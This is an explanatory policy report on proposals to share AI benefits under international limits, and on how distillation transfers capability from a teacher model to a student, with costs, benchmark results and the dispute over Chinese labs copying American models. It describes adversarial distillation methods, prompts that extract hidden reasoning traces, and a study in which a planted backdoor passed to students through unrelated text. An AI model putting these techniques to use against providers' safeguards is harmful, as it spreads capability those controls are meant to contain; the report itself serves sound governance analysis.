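# Can AI's benefits be shared without transferring dangerous capability?

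## What an AI bargain offers and what it tries to hold back

An AI bargain is a proposed exchange between the few states and companies that lead in artificial intelligence and the many that do not. The leaders would give others access to their models, their computing power or the income these bring in. In return, the recipients would accept limits on the AI they build themselves, usually verified by inspectors. The idea borrows from nuclear policy. In December 1953, President Eisenhower promised in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly that the United States would promote peaceful uses of atomic energy while reducing its dangers. Today's system of civilian nuclear cooperation under inspection grew from that speech.

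The case for a bargain starts with the uneven distribution of AI resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) estimated that the United States controls about 75 percent of global AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that states that cannot build or train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) must choose between dependency and weakness. A government in that position has little reason to sign limits that would keep it behind. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that binding rules on extreme AI risks will not win broad support unless the same deal includes access.

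A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to make weapons, or building still stronger AI. Such abilities often come with useful ones. A model that can check a hospital's software for security holes can also find those holes for an attacker, and a data centre that runs a tutoring service may also be able to train a new model. If the leader shares dangerous capabilities along with the economic benefits, it helps other states acquire what the limits are meant to contain.

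### What there is to share

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting them a little at a time to improve its answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a country's court rulings. It also changes the weights, but usually costs far less than the original training.

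Anyone who holds the weights and has enough suitable chips can run, alter and copy the model without asking permission. Many customers instead use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to the provider's computers and gets back only the output. A leader can also share compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips. Chips used to run models can often train them too.

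### Three proposals

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a club of states around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and work together to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. They could do this because the United States and these allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain and can shut a rule-breaker out of it. The shared benefits would include subsidised use of deployed frontier models, help tailoring models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, support for building domestic expertise, and cash. Members would withhold chips from states outside the club, and possibly also large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. The scheme would not cover models that add nothing meaningful to large-scale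 risks.

O'Keefe also identified the weak point, which is that a recipient could collect chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. The benefits therefore have to make the recipient stronger without doing damage if it defects. O'Keefe left the design of such benefits as an open problem.

Where O'Keefe sketched a pact, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) set out a range of options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They distinguish between sharing the resources that go into AI (compute, data, trained people, knowledge of training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. They give no fixed list of things to withhold, but for frontier systems they point to "structured access", in which an API limits how far an outside developer can change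 the model's behaviour. They are cautious because, under some forms of access, nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. For compute, they suggest that cloud providers classify what their customers run, to detect the training of high-risk models. They name the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one place to discuss these issues. As Brookings reported, it first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part.

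The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think nobody yet knows how to safely build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would halt their own frontier development and bring in other states. With narrow exceptions, it bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and further training of existing models above 10²³. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about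 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Someone secretly using a cluster of that size would have to run it continuously for about two years to exceed the 10²⁴ limit.

Members could keep using existing models, and could own and buy AI chips under supervision. In a companion post, MIRI adds access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries. The treaty would deny outsiders chips and the machines that make them, and members too would have to give up research that makes training much more efficient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also makes chips the main inducement. Its plan would bar a state from importing advanced chips until an international body had certified the state's regulation of frontier AI.

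### What the recipient ends up holding

These proposals mostly group benefits by what the giver hands over. Sorting the benefits by what the recipient ends up holding, roughly from least to most, makes it easier to see what might leak.

| Form of access | What the recipient holds | What it keeps if access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers, through an application or an API | The answers it has saved |
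| Hosted customization | Use of a model adapted to its own data, while the provider keeps the weights | Its data and the saved answers |
| Rented compute | Time on someone else's chips | Whatever it made there, including the weights of any model it trained |
| Sealed weights | A model on local machines that it can run but not read or copy | Saved answers if the seal holds, the whole model if it fails |
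| Weights in local custody | The model itself, on hardware under its own control | The model, with every copy and altered version |
| Know-how | Skill in training and running models | All of it |

The order is only approximate. A customer who rents enough compute can train a model and keep the weights, which may be worth more than being given an older model. Types of hardware also differ. Scher and colleagues would approve sales of AI chips between treaty members by default, because a chip is typically useful for only a few years. They would require the consensus of the treaty's executive council for every sale of chip-making equipment, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw with a supply of new chips for many years.

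Separability is the degree to which a form of access delivers benefit without giving the recipient lasting dangerous capability. It depends on how much benefit the access delivers and how much capability remains if the access ends. Cash is useful to almost any recipient and transfers no AI capability directly, although Dennis and colleagues note that the recipient can spend it on AI resources. API access leaves comparatively little capability behind, but its benefit depends on local conditions such as reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's people lack.

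Access can end even if no one breaks the agreement. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI development envisage an end to the agreement, because broad limits forgo the technology's benefits. A member may also leave. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). A state that leaves to race has a strong incentive not to cooperate, and the coalition would then have to resort to sanctions, sabotage or force. If access is through an API, the provider can switch it off without any such procedure.

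Recipients have reason to dislike access that leaves them with nothing once it ends, because it gives the provider leverage. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could break their promises and leave a country more dependent than before. They also list restrictions on developing competing models among the terms that could stunt a recipient's own technology, and an AI bargain makes such restrictions a condition of joining. The offer that is safest for the leader may therefore be the least attractive to the states it needs to win over.

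### How capability passes

Capability can pass to a recipient in four ways. One is distillation, in which the recipient sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ordinary API access is enough for this, so withholding the model's weights does not prevent it.

A recipient can also obtain the model's weights if the provider hands them over, a spy steals them, or engineers break open a sealed machine. The recipient then has the whole model permanently. This is why O'Keefe would impose cybersecurity requirements to prevent theft, in addition to export controls.

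Diverting compute means using chips in ways the provider did not agree to. The owner of a data centre that a leader helped equip for inference might use it to train a new model at night, or might send some of the chips elsewhere. Scher and colleagues devote much of their draft to this problem and propose on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

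That asymmetry matters for the remaining route, in which the recipient uses the model to speed up its own research. Its engineers ask the model for code, help with chip design or ideas for the next experiment. This involves no transfer of weights or diversion of chips, and it may break no rules. When access ends, the recipient keeps the results. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, which is partly why they were willing to permit inference. Models have improved a great deal since. By their argument, once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, controls must cover inference as well as training, and even access to plain answers would no longer be safe to provide.

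### Fixed and relative danger

How much this leakage matters depends on what the leader fears. A fixed danger is a level of capability that no one should spread, whoever is ahead, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A relative danger is the loss of the leader's advantage, which can grow even when everything the recipient learns is harmless in itself. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, similarly separate the risk that joint research advances harmful capabilities worldwide from the risk that it helps a rival catch up.

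The proposals use similar terms, but they differ in whether they try to prevent a danger that exists whoever leads in AI, preserve a lead over other countries, or both. O'Keefe's safety test is whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a fixed standard, though the plan also relies on the allies keeping their lead in chips. Scher and colleagues are so concerned about the danger itself that they accept losing the American lead under their treaty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), by contrast, recommends data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in AI compute.

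A safeguard can reduce one danger without reducing the other. If a provider trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the recipient's programmers can still use it to catch up. If the provider shares only a model that is months or years behind the frontier, it protects its lead, but it protects against pathogens only until older models become good enough to help make them. Sharing that narrows the gap may also draw a lagging state into a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which such a state enters only once its chances improve.

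A fixed level of capability also gets easier to reach over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. If that trend held for four years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 81, and a cheat who would have needed two years on 16 H100s would need about nine days. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. In a bargain without such restrictions, withholding a capability mostly delays the recipient, so anyone assessing what the recipient would keep has to compare it with what the recipient could have built or bought by then anyway.

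## How one model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Helen Toner noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). A company can distill a competitor's model in the same way, although providers' terms of service generally forbid it.

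### From prompts to a trained student

The student's developer first chooses prompts. The teacher's answers show only the skills that the prompts call for, so a developer who wants a better physics model has to find or write good physics problems. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says this is often the hardest part and that developers usually use around a million prompts.

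The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. Software can find bad answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. When DeepSeek prepared training data for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, it generated several answers to each question with an earlier version of the model and kept only the correct ones. After filtering, the student learns from better answers than the teacher gives on average.

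Last, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers. In the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert mentions many cases in which a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. He also observes that the best teacher is often a smaller model than the strongest one available. If so, a provider that withholds only its strongest model may still be offering the best teacher.

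### Two ways to compare student and teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Let T(v) be the probability that the teacher assigns to token v, and S(v) the probability that the student assigns to it.

The original form of the technique, which Google researchers introduced in 2015 as "knowledge distillation", trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A common way to do this is to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

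KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ), summed over every token v

The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.085. Training adds up the divergence at every position in the answer and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total, so at each position the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens.

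Commercial APIs generally return only the text, which rules out this form of distillation, as Interconnects points out. What most people now call distillation is ordinary next-token training on that text. Its loss at each position is:

loss = −log S(y), where y is the token that the teacher actually wrote

If the teacher wrote the first of the three tokens, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then makes that token more likely, but gives the student no information that the teacher assigned the second token twice the probability of the third.

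Averaged over many draws from the teacher, the next-token loss equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher (0.085 + 0.802 = 0.887 in the example). Training on sampled text therefore moves the student towards the same target, but with much more noise. A developer who cannot see the probabilities can partly compensate by collecting more text.

### When the teacher scores the student's own attempts

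A student model trained on its teacher's text learns to continue that text. In use, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher might never have made. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write the answers during training, while the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each step. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.) *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the student as determining where the teaching happens and the teacher as supplying the target.

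The standard objective swaps the two models in the formula, giving KL(S ‖ T), and averages it over the student's own answers, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The full calculation needs the teacher's probability for every possible token. The most common version uses only the token the student wrote, which gives the correct value on average, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). This amounts to giving each token a reward of log T(y) − log S(y). In the three-token example, the reward is about +0.34 for writing the first token and −0.69 for writing the third.

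The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the processor time. DeepSeek and Nvidia have since used the method to merge specialist models into one, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers. These companies had trained the teachers themselves and held the weights.

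A customer of a text-only API can't do the same, because the API doesn't reveal how likely the teacher would have been to produce a sentence it didn't write. But the common version of the method needs only one number per token, so an API that scored text submitted by customers would be enough, even if it never displayed a full set of probabilities.

### Where teacher outputs enter training

Developers build a modern model in stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text gives it broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the next-token loss to teach it to imitate good solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever succeeded.

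CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies four uses of teacher outputs across these stages. Developers can have the teacher generate tasks and worked solutions, known as synthetic data, for any stage. They can collect its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, for pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. They can also use it to remove duplicates, errors and junk from data they already have. During reinforcement learning, they can use it to grade the student's attempts.

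Cleaning is easy to overlook because the student may never be trained on text the teacher generated. But Interconnects suggests that most distillation is roughly of this kind, in that it uses many of the teacher's tokens to obtain a few good ones for training. A rule against training on a model's answers would not clearly cover cleaning.

CNAS and Lambert disagree about how useful grading is. CNAS argues that although any model can mark a simple sum, only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language. Lambert expects little gain, because grading by models is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use throughout reinforcement learning.

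The arithmetic supports Lambert on cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the model's main reinforcement learning phase generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost around $1 million in computing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, at $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, having it read 2 trillion tokens would cost $16 million, excluding the cost of writing the grades. A developer could still afford to have it grade a small number of hard problems.

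### Reasoning traces and the limits of imitation

The final answer to a mathematical problem may be a single number. A student model trained only on that number has very little text to learn from, and must learn to go from question to answer directly. A reasoning trace breaks the solution into steps, each easier to predict from the previous ones than the answer is from the question alone, and the student can learn to write out similar steps itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the examples in DeepSeek-R1's supervised data averaged around 5,000 tokens.

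Epoch AI concluded from R1's training that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a freshly pre-trained model into a competent reasoner. That would give companies a good reason to hide their models' traces, as many American developers do. Lambert thinks a frontier model's answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. Hiding them should therefore make an API much less useful for distillation, but CNAS warns that carefully written prompts can still get models to reveal them.

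Even with the traces, a developer still needs reinforcement learning to get the best performance. The student tries each problem many times, and training strengthens the habits that led to its successes. Another model's attempts can't replace the student's own, because they don't show which of the student's habits work. Generating the attempts accounts for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning, as Interconnects notes, and the student's developer has to pay for it.

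Imitation makes this stage much more productive. In earlier work, DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts at each problem and scored each attempt against the group's average. If all 64 fail, the student learns nothing from that problem. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 6 percent chance of at least one success in 64. If imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises above 99 percent.

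Toner told the senators that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but cannot steal an entire model. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. In an AI bargain, a cap on the recipient's computing power would therefore also limit how much it could gain from training on the teacher's answers.

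### What token probabilities give away

Filtering the teacher's answers by subject may not stop the student from learning a skill. In "subliminal learning", a student acquires a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to that trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a completely new skill could pass in this way.

The researchers created a tiny neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule that no existing text could contain. They then fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the rule. This teacher model's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.92).

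The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers removed anything that contained digits or words from the original task, and trained two fresh copies of the same Qwen model on the rest. One copy received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, minus any tokens that the filter would have removed. It reached an R² of 0.38 without training on any examples of the rule. A linear formula fitted to the real examples reached only 0.27, so the copy had learned some of the rule's more complicated structure. The other copy, which received only the text, learned to reply with four numbers, but its R² was 0.00, no better than always guessing the average.

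Text alone did carry other traits. A teacher skilled at counting letters wrote 11,000 ordinary answers, and a student trained on them improved its counting accuracy from 27 to 60 percent. The researchers also gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number sequences followed the rule 23.5 percent of the time. A student trained only on text followed it at most 17 percent of the time, and needed 4.5 million sequences to reach that rate. The comparison is rough because the two teachers differed, but it fits the mathematical finding that copying takes more data when the probabilities are hidden but is still possible.

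The letter-counting skill did not pass to a student built on a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron. This hidden transfer should therefore matter little to a state that trains its own model from scratch. It matters more if the leader offers API access to a specialised version of an openly available model, because the recipient can download the same base model and use it as the student. Dubiński and colleagues used deliberately artificial tasks and present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, leaving open how much it matters in practice. Still, a provider offering such access could not assume that blocking every answer about a dangerous subject would keep the student from learning the skill.

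For most APIs, ordinary distillation is the stronger reason to withhold probabilities. Thirty-two probabilities at each position give the student far more information than one chosen token, and scores for submitted text allow on-policy distillation. A provider that wants to slow copying would do best to return probabilities only to customers it trusts. Other customers would lose a useful way to gauge the model's confidence in an answer.

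### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the real exchanges were half that long, the total would be half as large.

At current prices for Claude Fable 5.2, that many tokens would cost:

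| How the tokens are billed | Price per million | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as output | $40 | $6 million | $16 million |
| All as output, in delayed batches | $20 | $3 million | $8 million |
| All as input | $8 | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |

Every exchange includes both a prompt and an answer, so at standard rates the bill would fall between the first and last rows.

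Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek-R1's supervised data at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming 800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each. (Its later figure of 5,000 tokens per example lowers the total to about 4 billion.) By the first estimate, which CNAS uses, the 16 million exchanges would contain 23 to 63 times as many tokens as R1's data. An equal share for each of the three companies would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's data, though CNAS states that the exchanges would exceed it "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among them. The actual shares were very unequal, and the company with the fewest exchanges made about 150,000, or at most about 4 billion tokens by the same method.

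A developer may not need that many tokens. At the standard output price, 6.4 billion tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost about $256,000, which is little for a state or a large company. The more expensive parts of the work, such as pre-training, would remain. DeepSeek pre-trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 400 billion is less than 3 percent of that.

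## How much capability the student model gains

The teacher's answers cost little, so the main question for a leader is how much of its model's ability passes to the student. One measure is the share of gap closed: the student's gain divided by the original difference in score between teacher and student. If b is the student's score before distillation, s its score afterwards and t the teacher's score, then:

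share of gap closed = (s − b) / (t − b)

A student that rises from 40 to 60 percent after learning from a teacher that scores 80 percent has closed half the gap. The share of the gap closed is negative if the training made the student worse. It depends heavily on the student's starting score, b, because a student that started close to its final score learned little from the teacher, even if that score is high.

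### DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains some of the most detailed published scores. In it, DeepSeek reports fine-tuning six smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. Four of these students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek trained the students on R1's text, including its reasoning traces, so a customer could do the same through any API that displayed the traces. The paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's probabilities.

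| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench uses recent problems from programming contests.

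On GPQA, the largest Qwen student scored 62.1 percent, 9.4 points below R1's 71.5. DeepSeek's comparison omits the students' scores before distillation, but this student's can be roughly bounded. Random guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25 percent, and another copy of the same Qwen model scored 55.0 percent after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. The original model presumably scored between the two. If so, distillation closed at least (62.1 − 55.0) / (71.5 − 55.0), or 43 percent, of its gap with R1, and at most (62.1 − 25) / (71.5 − 25), or 80 percent.

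On the other three tests, blind guessing scores close to zero. The same method gives these ranges for the 32-billion student:

| Test | Score after reinforcement learning alone | Score after distillation | R1's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78–91% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66–87% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47–97% |
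| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43–80% |

The range for MATH-500 is so wide that the figure is almost useless. Most of these models solve nearly every problem, so the result depends on a few points and on the student's starting score. The AIME results are clearer, and they show that the student acquired most of R1's ability in hard mathematics.

Smaller students gained less, and how much less depended on the subject. The 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26 percent on LiveCodeBench. Even if its GPQA score before training was no better than guessing, it closed at most 19 percent of the gap to R1's score. The students also differed in their starting models. DeepSeek built the two smallest from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics and the two larger ones from general versions, so the small models had some of their strength in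 mathematics before they were trained on R1's answers.

Distillation was also cheap. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. The copy trained by reinforcement learning alone made over five million attempts (more than 10,000 training steps of 512 attempts each) and still did worse than the distilled student on all four tests. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the students after distillation, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. A recipient who added that stage could probably beat the scores above.

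### Style in 2023, method in 2025

Imitation looked much less threatening two years earlier, when *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. These models picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing this shortfall because wrong answers could still sound like ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a base model that others could not match.

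Finished answers show a student model what a good answer looks like, and long reasoning traces also teach it to try an approach, check it and start again. After training on such traces, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 28.9 percent on AIME. OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, scored 9.3 percent, or 13.4 percent when it tried each problem 64 times and its most common answer was used.

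The traces may not account for all of the gain. DeepSeek's students started from much better base models than the LLaMA models of 2023, and DeepSeek had filtered its training examples for correctness. The earlier finding also still partly holds. On GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the same small student scored 33.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 49.9. Epoch AI likewise observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A small student seems to learn a method of working more readily than knowledge.

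### Smaller gains for larger students

A state with a serious AI programme would start from a better model than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Beyond Imitation* (September 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether stronger students still benefit. They had each student model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family learn from the next size up, using the teacher's full probabilities. They trained the students on grade-school mathematics and simple programming exercises, then tested them on 581 olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench) and 164 programming tasks (HumanEval).

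Larger student models gained less. The shares below use each teacher's score on the same tests, which is not available for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Student and teacher (billions of weights) | Gain in mathematics (points) | Share of gap closed | Gain in programming (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 from 1.7 | +4.30 | 27% | +3.66 | 15% |
| 1.7 from 4 | +2.58 | 23% | +2.44 | 15% |
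| 4 from 8 | 0.00 | 0% | +1.83 | 20% |
| 8 from 14 | −1.03 | – | +0.61 | – |

To explain the decline, Li and colleagues gave student models the first part of a correct solution and asked them to finish it. The 0.6-billion-parameter model succeeded 71 percent of the time and the 4-billion-parameter model 92 percent. The larger model could already follow most of the teacher's reasoning, so it had less to learn from it.

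Another possible explanation is that the 4-billion model had almost nothing to gain in mathematics, because its teacher scored less than two points higher. In programming, where that teacher led by nine points, the share of the gap closed did not fall. The programming figures come from very few tasks, though, since a gain of 1.83 points is three tasks out of 164. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, and they adjusted all the weights of the two smaller students but only a small set of added weights in the two larger ones. A country whose best model is close to the leader's would probably gain little from distillation, but the study doesn't show that a large model gains little from a teacher far ahead of it.

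### What distillation saves in computing power

Test scores do not measure how much computing power a recipient saves, which matters if a bargain limits its chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI were in roughly that position, having together spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did.

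The R1 students gave very different answers depending on the test. To match them on GPQA without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much pre-training computation. On MATH, it would have needed hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI distrusted such a large spread and looked for evidence on broader abilities. It found two rough indications:

- The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so its contribution to the saving could be smaller.
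- OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than their teachers. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some tests.

From this, Epoch AI estimated that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold reduction, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had four tenths, and the leader would still have a 2.5-to-one advantage.

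Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples measures a saving in data and the other a saving in model size, and neither is easy to convert into a saving in computation. Distilled models may also be tuned to well-known tests and do worse elsewhere. The estimate assumes that leading developers keep selling access to their best models. The student's developer also still has to pay for its own reinforcement learning.

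Learning from a teacher model can save much more computing power for a narrow ability than for general capability, which is the more worrying part of the estimate for an AI bargain. A recipient would still need a great deal of computing power to build a general rival to the frontier models, but might need far less to gain a particular dangerous skill, provided the teacher model demonstrated it.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

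The largest real-world case is China, where distillation's contribution is disputed. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reported. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

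CNAS supports the American view by arguing that the companies involved are skilled and face fierce competition, so it would be a remarkable mistake for them to put this much effort into something that was not worthwhile. It also notes that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, so developers there need another source, which American models can provide.

The blog Interconnected agrees about the shortage of data but limits it to independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it says distill because they lack data of their own. AI teams inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, it argues, can use data from their parent companies' businesses. On this view, cutting off access would set the independent companies back temporarily and matter little to the others. However, Alibaba's own researchers have also used OpenAI's models to generate training material for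 smaller Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's description of an April 2025 paper.

Lambert, who has built open models, thinks distillation helps but matters less as training relies more on reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. In Interconnects, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the much larger sets collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve their models.

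DeepSeek's experiments support the claim that engineering matters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, by reinforcement learning without worked solutions to imitate, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Reasoning traces from another company's model could have entered the pre-training data through the internet, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model existed. That model reached 22.3 percent, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reasoning without a teacher, although a 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's outputs, built on a newer Qwen model, reached 55.5 percent.

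A more recent dispute is about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's GPT models.

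Some of these claims are compatible, since distillation could be central to how Chinese companies work and still account for a modest part of their models' performance. There is also no single correct way to divide credit for that performance among training methods. If imitation raises a student's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work, the gain depends on both, and removing either could eliminate most of it.

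### What it would take to find out

Comparing American and Chinese models on public tests cannot settle how much capability distillation transfers. CNAS points out that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science, mathematics and programming, and lag on tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern if practical skills are easier to copy than abstract reasoning. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies chose to focus limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

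Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without distilled data, under otherwise identical conditions. Outsiders don't have the Chinese developers' base models or training data, and CNAS estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result could also go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding new uses for a teacher model's answers.

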